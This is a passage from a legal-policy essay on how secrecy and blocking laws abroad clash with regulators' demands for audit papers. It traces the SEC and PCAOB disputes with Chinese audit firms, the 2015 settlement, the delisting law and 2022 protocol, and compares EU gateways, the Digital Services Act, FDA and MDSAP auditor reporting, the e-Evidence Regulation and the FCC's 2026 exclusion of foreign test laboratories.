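Section 105 lets the PCAOB punish a registered firm that does not produce its papers, and in return requires the board to keep them confidential. Documents the board receives in inspections and investigations are "confidential and privileged as an evidentiary matter" until someone presents them in a public proceeding, so an investor suing the audited company cannot subpoena them from the board. Section 105 also lets the board share them with the SEC and, when it thinks this necessary to protect investors, with the Attorney General and other federal and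 state authorities, which must keep them confidential too. These rules protect the client well against plaintiffs but would reassure a Chinese official less, because American prosecutors could receive the documents and a trial is a public proceeding.

Section 106, which covers foreign firms, originally contained the "deemed consent" provision, but Congress replaced it with a direct duty in 2010. Under the current text, codified in the U.S. Code as *Foreign public accounting firms*, a foreign firm that issues an audit report or "performs audit work" must produce its papers when the SEC or the PCAOB asks, so it can no longer argue that its part was immaterial. It must also name an agent in the United States to receive requests. An American firm that relies on the foreign firm's work must produce the foreign papers too, and must get the foreign firm's agreement to this beforehand.

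The 2010 amendment also made a "willful refusal to comply" with a request a violation of the Act. Until then, Luo explains, the only remedy the statute specified for an ignored SEC subpoena was to ask a federal court to enforce it. The amendment let the SEC treat the refusal itself as misconduct and, under its own rules of practice, suspend the firm from auditing companies that file accounts with it. A final provision lets SEC or PCAOB staff accept papers "through alternate means, such as through foreign counterparts". Over the next few years, the firms and the SEC disputed the meaning of "willful" and whether the SEC had to use those alternate means.

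### Longtop

Between 2007 and 2010 many Chinese companies joined American exchanges by reverse merger, in which a private company merges into a shell that is already listed and so avoids the checks of a public offering. Some of their accounts turned out to be unreliable, and investors lost billions of dollars. The SEC asked the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) for help under a 1994 memorandum, which did not mention audit papers and let either side refuse a request on the grounds of its own public interest. According to Luo, the SEC sent 21 requests in 16 investigations from 2009 on and received nothing.

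The first court case concerned Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company listed in New York. Deloitte's Shanghai firm had been its auditor since at least 2007 and resigned in May 2011, citing numerous indicators of fraud in its resignation letter (Accounting Today, *SEC Files Motion to Dismiss Deloitte Subpoena*). The SEC subpoenaed Deloitte's papers on 27 May. Deloitte did not produce them, and in September the SEC (2011) asked a federal court in Washington to enforce the subpoena. Deloitte had itself reported signs of fraud, so it had little reason to protect Longtop, though it may have wanted to protect its earlier audits from scrutiny.

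In October 2011 the CSRC and the finance ministry called in six audit firms, including Deloitte and the other Big Four affiliates. Dahua's representative later testified that the officials said firms could not give audit papers directly to overseas regulators, that those that did so without permission would face legal penalties, and that foreign authorities should take their requests to the Chinese ones. The CSRC then repeated this in an unpublished letter to the firms.

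The Longtop case paused for six months while the SEC negotiated with Chinese officials. The talks broke down, and the SEC asked the court to resume the case in January 2013, according to Courthouse News. By then the SEC had also begun using its new power against the firms.

### The case against five firms

In May 2012 the SEC (2012) charged Deloitte's Shanghai firm with refusing to hand over its audit papers on another client, a solar-panel maker. In December it brought similar charges against the Big Four's Chinese affiliates and Dahua over nine more companies. All ten companies were under investigation for fraud.

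Dahua's client sold seafood and an algae-based drink. It had paid $27 million for a company whose main asset, the know-how for the drink, had sold for $8,600 five months earlier. The SEC wanted to see how Dahua had satisfied itself about the value. The client gave the SEC its own documents, except some it considered privileged, and some of its executives testified. The client did not claim that Chinese law prevented this. But Dahua withheld its papers after asking the finance ministry and then the CSRC, both of which told it not to send them.

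Cameron Elliot, an administrative law judge at the SEC, heard the case in July 2013 and ruled on 22 January 2014. His decision, *In the Matter of BDO China Dahua CPA Co., Ltd* (2014), depends on the meaning of "willful refusal to comply". The firms argued that the phrase required bad faith, but Elliot disagreed.

He read "refusal" to mean simply a failure to comply, because otherwise a firm could escape punishment by never openly saying no. The PCAOB already interpreted a similar provision in section 105 this way. In civil securities law, "willful" usually means that someone intended the act, not that they knew it was unlawful, and he thought it had the same meaning in two other sections of Sarbanes-Oxley. Wilful refusal therefore meant "choosing not to act after receiving notice that action was requested". A firm's motive made no difference, so good faith was not a defence.

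Dahua's representative testified that the firm had "no choices". Elliot gave this testimony no weight, partly because the firm's emails said that it had "decided to withhold" the papers. But Dahua used those words when reporting what the finance ministry had told it to do, so they are weak evidence that it chose freely. They matter only because Elliot defined choice to include any knowing failure to produce papers.

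The firms also asked Elliot to apply comity, as a court would before ordering the production of documents. He replied that the SEC was deciding who could practise before it, not asking anyone to enforce its requests, so it did not matter whether a court would have enforced them. By this reasoning, a regulator avoids the balancing exercise that American courts developed after *Aérospatiale*, and an auditor that obeys its own country's law loses the foreign market.

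The firms also argued that even if they sent the papers, the SEC could suspend them if a Chinese court convicted them for doing so, because SEC rules provide for suspending accountants with certain convictions. Elliot called this "fanciful", since the SEC was unlikely to punish a firm for a conviction that its own request had caused.

#### Good faith and the penalty

Elliot did consider good faith when he chose the penalty. He used the test from *Rogers*, the Swiss holding company's case, under which a party must have tried everything that a reasonable person would have tried. He found that the firms had failed it long before the SEC asked for anything, and wrote that their behavior demonstrated "gall" rather than good faith. They had registered knowing that they might have to produce papers, had named American agents to receive requests, and had kept auditing American-listed companies in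 the hope that the governments would resolve the problem.

He nevertheless rejected the permanent ban that the SEC's enforcement staff wanted. The firms had not intended to defraud anyone, and they had feared what he called "potentially draconian" Chinese law. He suspended the Big Four affiliates from all practice before the SEC for six months and only censured Dahua, which had already left the American market.

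An expert for the firms had warned that 118 companies might need new auditors and that their American shares could lose $209 billion in value if all were delisted. Elliot was unconvinced. Five other firms, four in the United States and one in Hong Kong, had audited Chinese companies and handed over their audit papers without mentioning state secrets. The SEC's expert said the studies behind the forecast mostly concerned companies delisted because they were failing.

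Elliot issued a public and a sealed version of the decision. He redacted most of his findings on Chinese law from the public version because he feared that his candour would disturb the SEC's talks with the CSRC. Readers of that version therefore cannot tell how far he thought Chinese law prohibited disclosure, though under his definition of wilful refusal the answer did not affect whether the firms were liable.

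### Luo's objections

Luo thinks that the firms probably deserved some punishment but that Elliot misread the statute. He argues that courts give "willful" different meanings in different settings, and that the civil cases equating it with "intentional" were about whether conduct that was already unlawful could be sanctioned. Under section 106, a refusal is unlawful only if it is willful. No court had interpreted a provision of this kind, so the general rule does not settle what "willful" means there.

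Luo thinks the two sections Elliot cited do not settle the question either. One lets the SEC remove a PCAOB member who wilfully breaks the law, which again concerns the sanction. The other forbids anyone barred from the profession from wilfully continuing to work in it. Elliot interpreted that section by its purpose, so Luo argues he should have done the same with section 106. Both points are fair, but they show only that other readings were possible.

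Luo then infers the purpose of section 106 from its provision on alternate means. Congress apparently expected the SEC to work through foreign regulators at least some of the time. He argues that if any knowing failure to produce papers can lead to suspension, the SEC will always threaten the firm and never go through the firm's government. He adds that this would undermine the SEC's agreements with other regulators, which let a foreign regulator refuse a request that would breach its own law, while an audit firm would lose its livelihood for refusing on the same ground.

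The prediction did not come true in the Chinese case, where the SEC agreed a year later to request papers through the CSRC first. The firms had appealed by then, and the weakness of the ruling may have encouraged the SEC to compromise. But the statute says only that staff "may" accept papers by another route, so it is hard to read as requiring them to try that route.

Luo's best argument is a hypothetical. A British firm receives an SEC request, sends the papers to the British government at once and presses for permission to transfer them. The government refuses in writing. The firm has done everything it could, yet under Elliot's definition it has wilfully refused. It also seems to lack good faith, because it took on the client knowing that the government might refuse. Luo writes that a firm in a country with a secrecy law could hardly ever show good faith. Elliot's treatment of Dahua supports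 this, since he held that even the firm that "came closest" fell short because it left the market only after the SEC had charged it.

Luo's last objection is that SEC suspensions exist to protect the reliability of financial reporting, not to punish. Suspending the British firm would not make other firms more diligent, and it could leave honest companies without an auditor. Elliot answers this well by pointing out that if no regulator can check a firm's work, investors bear the risk that it is poor, however cooperative the firm has been. Luo would address that risk by requiring companies to warn investors that the SEC may be unable to see their auditor's papers.

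He proposes to read "willful" as "not acting in good faith", which would restore the conflicting-law defence. The firm would first have to show that foreign law forbids disclosure of the particular papers, and then that it looked for another way to disclose them, such as a waiver, and handed over whatever the law did not cover. It would still lose if it had sought out the legal obstacle, for instance by colluding with a government to pass a ban. The SEC would bear the final burden of persuasion.

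Luo thinks the Big Four affiliates would probably fail the first two parts of his test. Before the charges, they passed the CSRC's position on to the SEC but did not ask the CSRC to examine the papers for state secrets. After the charges, they pressed the CSRC to act, and Deloitte began screening a file and admitted that only a fairly small part of it was secret. Dahua's case is a little better, since it told the SEC that it had sought consent without success from the CSRC, the finance ministry, the state secrets bureau and the archives bureau.

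### The same defence in Hong Kong

Four months after Elliot's decision, the Hong Kong court ruled on the Standard Water papers, which EY's mainland firm, Hua Ming, had prepared. Hua Ming was one of the firms Elliot had suspended. Unlike Elliot, the Hong Kong judge had to determine whether Chinese law forbade disclosure, because EY could plead a reasonable excuse.

EY did not ask the mainland authorities for permission, and Luo finds nearly the same fault in the Big Four affiliates. Luo also reads the 2009 rule that the firms relied on as requiring approval only for papers that "involve any state secrets", which fits the Hong Kong experts' view that China had no blanket ban.

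Dahua's evidence shows that Chinese officials had told the firms, in person and then in writing, that they could not send papers abroad directly. The Hong Kong ruling leaves this out. An expert's opinion that the statute is narrower than the officials say will not much reassure an auditor in Beijing who receives that warning. However, Hua Ming had disputed the CSRC's authority over it in the Standard Water case, which makes it harder to believe that it stayed silent in Washington only because it wished to obey the CSRC.

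The Hong Kong judge could order EY to produce the papers, and the regulator there got them, but Elliot could only suspend the firms, which would not by itself have given the SEC any audit papers.

### The settlement

Both sides asked the SEC's commissioners to review Elliot's decision. The firms' appeal, *Respondents' Petition for Review of ALJ's Initial Decision* (2014), disputed his reading of "willful refusal", and the enforcement staff thought the suspension too lenient. In May 2014 the commissioners agreed to hear both appeals, so the suspension never took effect. The ruling became final only against Dahua, which had not appealed.

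In July 2013, while Elliot's hearing was under way, the CSRC gave the SEC Deloitte's papers on Longtop, the first audit papers it had ever supplied. An SEC official had said earlier in the litigation that getting papers through the CSRC was not viable and was unlikely to become so. The CSRC supplied more papers after July, and in January 2014 the SEC and Deloitte jointly asked the court to dismiss the Longtop case. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and Deloitte China Affiliate Resolve Subpoena Enforcement Action* attributes the request to the CSRC's recent cooperation. The court therefore never decided whether an ordinary SEC subpoena reaches an audit firm in Shanghai. By March 2014 the CSRC had also supplied papers on five of the nine companies in the Big Four affiliates' case. The SEC had not asked it about the other four.

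The four firms settled in February 2015. Each accepted a censure and paid $500,000, and the SEC suspended the case for four years on condition that they followed a new procedure:

1. The SEC sends its request to the CSRC and notifies the firm.
2. The firm gives its papers to the CSRC and declares to the SEC, normally within 90 days, that it has handed over everything. It lists any page that it thinks Chinese law protects, with the author, date, subject and reason, as far as Chinese law permits.
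3. The CSRC reviews the papers and passes them on.
4. The firm certifies to the SEC, within ten days of hearing that the papers have arrived, that its production to the CSRC was complete, and describes how it searched.

A firm that failed to give either statement had 20 days to correct the failure. After that, the SEC could bar it for six months from issuing audit reports or doing at least half the work on one, and the firm could not appeal to a court. If two or more productions were seriously late or incomplete without justification under American law, the SEC could revive the whole case.

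This procedure removed most of the conflict for the firms. They had to do only what Chinese law allowed, and the CSRC took responsibility for what left the country. The SEC gave up direct access, and Chinese officials could remove pages from files before the SEC received them. Nobody revived the case, and it ended in February 2019.

### From auditors to their clients

The settlement concerned fraud investigations and did not cover the PCAOB's routine inspections, in which staff choose some of a firm's recent audits and check the work. Firms that audit American-listed companies must undergo an inspection at least every three years, whether or not anyone suspects fraud. In 2013 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and the finance ministry about documents for its investigations, but it later found the cooperation insufficient. It still could not inspect firms in mainland China or examine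 the mainland part of audits by Hong Kong firms.

Article 177 of China's Securities Law took its present form in March 2020. In April, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated about $310 million of sales. The US Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act without opposition in May, and it became law that December.

The Act puts pressure on the companies that use the auditor. Each year the PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting or investigating firms "completely" in any jurisdiction. The SEC then identifies the listed companies whose auditors are in those jurisdictions. After three consecutive years on the list, a company's shares could no longer trade on any American exchange or over the counter. The SEC must impose the ban once the years have passed, whereas it had been free not to use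 section 106.

On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not completely inspect or investigate audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. The SEC named the first companies in March 2022, and Chinese shares in New York fell sharply. By the end of the year it had named more than 170.

China began to shift its position in April, when the CSRC proposed deleting from its 2009 rule a requirement that foreign inspections rely mainly on Chinese regulators. On 12 August five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later the PCAOB signed a protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry.

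According to the PCAOB, the protocol guaranteed that the board alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. It also guaranteed that the board's staff would see complete, unredacted working papers, could keep the information they needed, and could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits. These terms went well beyond the 2015 settlement, under which firms could propose to withhold pages and the CSRC decided what to send.

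The two sides did not publish the text of their agreement, and their descriptions of it differ slightly. The PCAOB described "direct access" to people, while the CSRC said that papers would pass through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be true if Chinese officials are present but do not interfere. The arrangement also lets China keep its ban on unapproved transfers, because its own regulators approve each one.

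#### What the inspectors found

More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong from September 2022, inspecting four audits by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December the board reported that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 determination, which stopped the count of years towards delisting. That month Congress also shortened the period before delisting from three years to two. The board said it would consider a new determination immediately if Chinese authorities obstructed it again.

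The inspection reports came out in May 2023. In all four of KPMG's audits and three of PwC's four, the inspectors found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB called the results unacceptable but in line with first inspections elsewhere. Eight audits are too few to judge the two firms, and the inspectors did not pick them at random. But results this bad make it unlikely that anyone steered the inspectors towards good files. In November 2023 the board fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests, which suggests that the board could investigate as well as inspect.

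The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited mainland China for the first time in October 2026. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he spent four days there, watched an inspection in Shanghai, and met the head of the CSRC and a vice finance minister in Beijing on 14 October. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued full access. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement as Washington scrutinizes it more closely. That scrutiny goes back at least to February 2025, when the president asked in a memorandum on investment whether audits of companies covered by the delisting law met adequate standards.

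### What produced access?

The timing suggests that the threat to auditors partly worked. For years the CSRC had answered none of the SEC's requests. Luo notes that it set out a procedure for screening papers only after the SEC had charged the firms, and the first file arrived during the hearing. Nobody had imposed any penalties yet, but the firms had a reason to lobby Beijing, which had its own reason to keep them in business. The charges can't be given sole credit, however, because the PCAOB and the CSRC were negotiating their own agreement in the same months.

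The threat to delist clients achieved much more than the threat to suspend auditors. Within twenty months of the delisting law, China accepted unredacted inspections of the kind it had resisted since the PCAOB began. One reason is probably that delisting threatened large Chinese companies directly, and they could not have avoided it by changing to another firm in mainland China or Hong Kong. Suspending the Big Four affiliates would have hurt partners in Shanghai and Beijing, but some clients could have found other auditors. The law also left China little hope that American officials would lose interest.

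The departure of the five state-owned companies complicates this success. They included some whose files the Chinese government would have most wanted to keep in China, and the PCAOB could not inspect audits done after they left. The inspectors may therefore have gained complete access to a less sensitive set of files, and China did not concede that Americans may see everything its auditors hold.

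Negotiation without a threat had failed. The 1994 memorandum produced no audit papers in its first nineteen years, and the talks over Longtop broke down. But neither suspension nor delisting could have given Chinese auditors a legal way to send files. Only the Chinese authorities could do that, and both the 2015 procedure and the 2022 protocol worked because they did. Threats seem to have been necessary in China, though not everywhere, since regulators in several European countries reached agreements with the PCAOB without a delisting law.

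The threat of delisting works only if allowing inspections protects Chinese companies from it. In May 2025 two senior Republicans in Congress, John Moolenaar and Rick Scott, asked the SEC to delist 25 of these companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, citing their links to China's military. If the SEC delisted them while PCAOB inspectors still had full access, the CSRC would have much less reason to keep letting the inspectors in.

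## Rules and agreements that permit disclosure abroad

China opened an official channel for audit papers only under American pressure. Other governments have arranged channels in advance through statutory gateways and access agreements. A statutory gateway is a legal provision that permits a disclosure a secrecy rule would otherwise forbid. In an access agreement, regulators in two countries agree on how one may inspect auditors or obtain papers in the other's country.

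Only a legislature can create a gateway, because a gateway changes the law that binds the auditor. Regulators can sign access agreements themselves, but these can't permit what the legislature has forbidden. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Enters Into Agreement with Lithuanian Audit Regulator* (2025) notes that the agreement Lithuania's audit regulator signed with the PCAOB in November 2025 creates no binding obligations and does not supersede domestic law. A country with strict secrecy rules therefore tends to need both a gateway and an access agreement.

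### The five conditions in Article 47

The EU combines them in Article 47 of Directive 2006/43/EC, its directive on statutory audits (the audits that the law requires companies to have). The article lets member states allow audit papers to go to a regulator outside the EU, but does not oblige them to. The current text, which EUR-Lex (2026) publishes, sets five conditions:

1. The papers concern the audit of a company that has issued securities in the foreign country, or that belongs to a group publishing consolidated accounts there.
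2. The foreign regulator requests the papers, and the auditor's home regulator passes them on.
3. The European Commission has declared that the foreign regulator meets adequate requirements.
4. The two regulators have agreed working arrangements on a reciprocal basis.
5. Any transfer of personal data complies with EU data-protection law.

The working arrangements must ensure that the foreign regulator gives reasons for its request and that its current and former staff are bound by professional secrecy. The arrangements must also protect the client's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, and allow the regulator to use the papers only to oversee auditors, check the quality of their work and investigate them.

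The home regulator can refuse a request if the transfer would harm the sovereignty, security or public order of the EU or the member state. It can also refuse if its own country has already started court proceedings against the same people over the same actions, or has already passed final judgment on the auditor for them. Commercial embarrassment to the client is not a ground for refusal, though a reluctant regulator could cite the duty to protect the client's commercial interests.

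Article 47 also allows an auditor to send papers directly to the foreign regulator, but only in exceptional cases. The foreign regulator must have opened an investigation and must tell the home regulator about each request beforehand, with its reasons. The home regulator must have the same direct access in the other country. The transfer must not interfere with the auditor's duties to its home regulator, and the rules on secrecy and use still apply.

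These rules and agreements give auditors a lawful route for disclosing papers abroad, and the lack of such a route is one of the four conditions for a true conflict. Auditors still may not send papers abroad on their own. Because use of the papers is limited, only audit regulators can obtain them this way. The investors who sued KPMG's Belgian firm over Lernout & Hauspie could not have used this route, and neither could an American prosecutor who wanted the papers for a case against the client.

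### The pump manufacturer in Ireland

Suppose the pump manufacturer's home country is Ireland and its bondholders are American. Section 1568 of Ireland's Companies Act, in the Law Reform Commission's *Companies Act 2014* (2014), sets out the procedure for applying Article 47. The PCAOB sends its request to the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA) and explains why it wants the papers. IAASA decides whether the conditions are met and, if they are, authorises the transfer. It can order the firm to produce the papers, even if only to decide whether to refuse the request, and the firm must comply.

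The firm has therefore obeyed an Irish order and has not itself sent anything to Washington. Sending the papers directly would have broken Irish law unless IAASA had allowed it as an exceptional case.

Section 1568 sets no deadline for IAASA, so the sixty days allowed by the American order could run out before IAASA acts. The PCAOB's staff also need not wait for papers that come through IAASA, so the firm depends on their willingness to do so.

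The other problem is the purpose of the request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1297* (2022) declares the American regulators adequate, but it covers the SEC only when it investigates auditors. An SEC inquiry into the pump manufacturer's invented sales would fit the gateway badly if nobody suspected the auditor, though a regulator that finds a third of a company's sales were invented will usually have questions for the auditor too. Securities regulators can also use a separate 2016 memorandum of their international organisation, IOSCO, which commits its signatories to obtain audit papers for one another's investigations.

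A group audit can bypass the procedure. Section 1520 of the same Act, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Rules of confidentiality in relation to entities in third countries* (2018), stops secrecy rules from impeding the transfer of documents that a parent company's auditor abroad needs for the group accounts. As in Belgium, American authorities can then obtain those copies without the protections in Article 47.

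Irish law also lets IAASA use its working arrangements to get papers from a foreign auditor of a subsidiary. Where no arrangement exists, the EU directive makes the group's auditor responsible for delivering them. If foreign law prevents this, the group's auditor must keep evidence that it took proper steps to get access. European law thus accepts a documented legal obstacle as a reason for not delivering the papers, whereas Elliot, the SEC's judge, treated any knowing failure to produce papers as wilful refusal.

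### Adequacy decisions

The Commission's decision on the PCAOB and the SEC applies from 1 August 2022 to 31 July 2028. It replaced a decision that expired on 31 July 2022. The Commission set an end date because it wants the two sides to reach mutual reliance, where each would accept the other's inspections and transfer papers only in exceptional cases. They have not yet reached it. The Commission can repeal the decision early if American rules change.

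Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2022) records that Britain, by contrast, granted the same two American bodies adequacy for an indefinite period in regulations made in July 2022. This is more convenient for auditors but gives the UK less leverage to ask for anything in return.

An adequacy decision does not by itself permit disclosure, because the regulators also need reciprocal working arrangements. When Britain left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), became a foreign authority under Article 47. The FRC and IAASA signed a memorandum in October 2024 but had to limit it to auditors registered in both countries. According to the text published by the FRC, this was because the Commission had not declared the FRC adequate and the two regulators had no reciprocal working arrangements.

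A year later, the European Commission supplied the EU's missing declaration of adequacy in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1992* (2025). The decision notes that Britain had already granted adequacy to every member state, and that each member state's regulator still needs working arrangements with the FRC before papers can be transferred. A recital mentions the end of the decision's "period of application", but none of its articles sets one.

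Two neighbours with closely related audit laws therefore went almost five years without a full gateway for disclosure because of missing paperwork. An auditor whose disclosure fell within that gap would have been genuinely prohibited from making it and unable to lift the prohibition.

Data protection rules can also hold up a transfer. The Commission reads the directive's fifth condition as requiring compliance with the GDPR's chapter on international transfers. It also expects member states to ensure that American authorities do not pass personal data on without the home regulator's agreement. The PCAOB can promise not to use its power to share papers with prosecutors, but a European regulator has little remedy if it breaks that promise.

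If an audit firm's papers are in a second member state, that state's regulator must also expressly agree to the transfer. An American request to IAASA about an Irish group could therefore be held up if the Belgian regulator has not agreed to transfer the papers on the group's Belgian subsidiary.

### Thirty agreements

The PCAOB's agreements are the best evidence that the European model works. The PCAOB says it signs them to reduce administrative burdens and the legal conflicts that foreign firms may face at home. The earliest on its list is with Australia, from 2007. Britain and Switzerland signed in 2011, Germany in 2012 and France in 2013, but Belgium only in 2021. Cyprus became the thirtieth in December 2025, a month after Lithuania (PCAOB, 2025).

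Accounting Today's *PCAOB agrees on audit regulation deal with Lithuania* reports that the Lithuanian protocol allows, among other things, the exchange of information, help with investigations, joint inspections and the sharing of working papers. The Cypriot protocol came with a separate agreement on personal data. The PCAOB's announcement about Lithuania mentions only the protocol, so transfers of personal data from Lithuania may depend on another safeguard or still be awaiting one.

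After the 2016 adequacy decision, several member states used these agreements to organise joint inspections with American regulators, and some also divided parts of a file inspection with them. The home regulator leads any joint inspection in the EU. The PCAOB's 2017 agreement with Ireland covered firms whose American-listed clients were worth about $75 billion, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inks agreement with Irish audit regulator*.

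The board has inspected firms in more than 50 foreign jurisdictions, at least 20 of which had no agreement, presumably because local law did not prevent inspections. Agreements are meant for countries where it would, so the lack of one is weak evidence about whether a conflict exists.

The system's weakness is that it needs regular renewal. The PCAOB's list shows new announcements for Germany and Finland, which first signed in 2012 and 2013, within a few months of the 2016 adequacy decision. The same may happen after July 2028. If the Commission and the United States had a dispute over another matter before then, audit regulators on good terms with each other could lose their channel for sharing information.

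### Writing the exception into the secrecy rule

A legislature that creates a new kind of audit can avoid some conflicts between secrecy and disclosure by defining the auditor's secrecy duty and its limits together. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 requires the auditors to keep what they learn confidential, even after the audit ends. But this duty must not adversely affect the performance of the audit or the Act's other provisions, particularly those on transparency, supervision and enforcement.

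When the European Commission investigates a suspected breach, Article 67 of the Digital Services Act lets it demand information from the audit organisation as well as the platform. The Act's secrecy rule does not cover this disclosure, so the auditor cannot cite that rule as a reason to refuse. The platform sends the full audit report to its national regulator and the Commission, and may publish a version without the confidential passages. The first round of reports came out in late 2024.

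This removes the prohibition itself, at least for disclosure to European supervisors. That probably holds even for a Belgian auditor bound to secrecy by criminal law, since an EU regulation applies directly in Belgium and the criminal code excuses disclosures that the law requires. It does not help the auditor if an American court wants the same file, because Article 37 only protects the working of the EU's own Act.

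The model also depends on no third country being able to restrict disclosure. AliExpress and Temu, two shopping platforms with Chinese owners, are both subject to these audits, and an auditor may need records or interviews from engineers in China to check how a recommendation system works. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law may require Chinese approval for this. European legislators can keep their own secrecy rule from obstructing the Commission, but they can't grant that approval.

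### Auditors who agree to report

American food regulation relies on auditors accepting a duty to disclose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect only a small share of the foreign factories and farms that supply the United States. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, it recognises accreditation bodies, which accredit auditors to inspect and certify these suppliers. An importer may need a certificate to use a faster import programme, and the FDA can demand one for a food it considers risky.

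An accredited auditor must notify the FDA immediately, naming the supplier, if it discovers a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health. This duty also applies to consultative audits, which suppliers commission for their own use. If a supplier in Peru commissions one to look for problems before an inspection and the auditor finds salmonella, the FDA might therefore learn of it almost as soon as the supplier does.

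The FDA's scheme partly protects auditors against claims from the suppliers they report. An applicant for accreditation must show that it has the authority to do what the scheme requires, and a private firm gets this authority through its contracts. Suppliers who sign those contracts agree in advance that the auditor may notify the FDA, so contractual confidentiality does not prevent it. Foreign governments can also become accredited auditors, and a government that notifies the FDA itself is unlikely to prosecute anyone for doing so.

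However, a contract can't override a criminal ban or a blocking statute. The scheme assumes that local law lets the client consent to disclosure, which is a reasonable assumption for a fruit exporter in most countries but a less safe one in China. Suppliers with something to hide can also avoid the scheme by choosing one of the many private food audits that supermarkets commission outside it, which the disclosure duty doesn't cover.

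Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, fully operational since 2017, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators jointly approve and supervise the auditing organisations, which are mostly private certification bodies. The organisations' contracts with manufacturers must allow them to share audit results with the participating regulators. If an auditor finds fraud, a threat to public health or a sufficiently serious set of failures, it must alert the regulators within five working days, ahead of the report.

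Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), the client consents to disclosure and the regulators routinely receive the report together, so a foreign regulator seldom needs to compel the auditor to disclose it. Canada has required an MDSAP certificate for all but the lowest-risk class of devices since 2019, and the FDA accepts the reports in place of its own routine inspections.

The regulators keep their separate powers, though. The FDA can still inspect a factory when it suspects a particular problem, and the ordinary law would apply to a manufacturer that resists. The programme also covers only its members. The EU is only an observer, and China, where many devices are made, does not take part, so no Chinese authority has approved the sharing.

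### Sending the conflict to a judge

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets a prosecutor or judge in one member state order a communications or hosting company in another to hand over data for a criminal case, without going through the second state's courts. Some of these companies must also obey foreign laws, such as those of the United States, and the regulation recognises that orders will sometimes conflict with them.

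Article 17 gives them a procedure:

1. The company has ten days to file a reasoned objection explaining which foreign law applies and what it forbids. It cannot object merely because the data sits on a server abroad, or because the foreign country has no similar kind of order.
2. The authority that issued the order reconsiders it. If it wants to go ahead, it must refer the matter to a court in its own country, and the company need not hand anything over in the meantime.
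3. The court decides whether the foreign law really applies and prohibits the disclosure. If it doesn't, the order stands.
4. If the conflict is real, the court weighs the interest the foreign law protects, the connections of the case and the company to each country, the seriousness of the crime, the urgency of the evidence and the penalties the company would face. It may ask the foreign authorities for information, and it then upholds or lifts the order.

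These factors resemble the American ones after *Aérospatiale*, except that they included the danger to the company from the start. The company can also raise the conflict before it disobeys anyone, which an auditor in the Tenth Circuit could not do. If the court lifts the order, the company is no longer compelled to disclose. If the court upholds it, the true conflict remains and the company must choose which law to break. Refusing to comply with the order can cost it up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

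The Commission's 2018 draft gave foreign states more say. Where a foreign law protected fundamental rights or national security, the court would have had to consult that country's authorities and lift the order if they objected. Legislators dropped this requirement, so a court in the investigating country weighs its own country's needs against the foreign law. Halkerston's figures on the French blocking statute suggest how courts may decide.

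The regulation does not apply directly to audit firms, and after less than four months there is little evidence of how it works in practice. It could still reach an auditor's papers through the company that hosts them. That company would have ten days to notice the problem in files it has probably never opened, and it could easily miss a professional secrecy rule that binds the auditor.

### Exclusion

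On 29 October 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided instead to stop using foreign auditors it can't supervise. Phones, cameras, computers and most other electronics that emit radio signals need FCC authorisation before sale in the United States, and the authorisation relies on tests by recognised private laboratories. From 1 December 2028 the FCC will recognise laboratories, certification bodies and the bodies that accredit laboratories only if they are in the United States or a "Reciprocal Economy". A Reciprocal Economy is a territory that has a mutual recognition agreement with the United States, under which each side accepts the other's laboratories, or a trade agreement with similar terms.

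The rule partly restores an older one. Until 2015, the FCC accepted tests only from the United States and countries with such agreements (FCC, 2026). Much of the testing then moved to China, whose share in the previous year was 82.3%, according to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told reporters that laboratories in the United States do about 4%, according to The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*.

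The FCC had several reasons for its order, and secrecy law was not the main one. Carr complained that laboratories see confidential product information months before a device goes on sale and could steal it or let insecure equipment through. American laboratories also get no equivalent access to China. But the order also relies on the FCC having no direct authority in these places and no agreement between governments to support oversight and enforcement. The PCAOB had earlier made the same complaint about China.

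Once the FCC stops recognising a laboratory, the laboratory no longer has to produce anything for it, so it no longer matters what Chinese law says about sending test files abroad. Manufacturers bear the cost. In May The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried estimates that testing a device costs between $400 and $1,300 in China, against $3,000 to $4,000 in the United States. That month the FCC had also asked for views, in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), on softer measures, including a $20,000 fee for each device tested in a country without an agreement. The fee would have far exceeded the price of testing in either country, so it would have worked much like a ban.

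The FCC had already tried excluding laboratories by ownership, and it still does so alongside the new rule. In November 2026 it withdrew recognition from the Shenzhen laboratory of the Swiss testing group SGS because a Chinese state-owned company held 15% of the laboratory, above the 10% limit. According to D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*, the laboratory replied that SGS appointed seven of its ten directors and chose its manager. The FCC applied the threshold regardless of who ran the laboratory.

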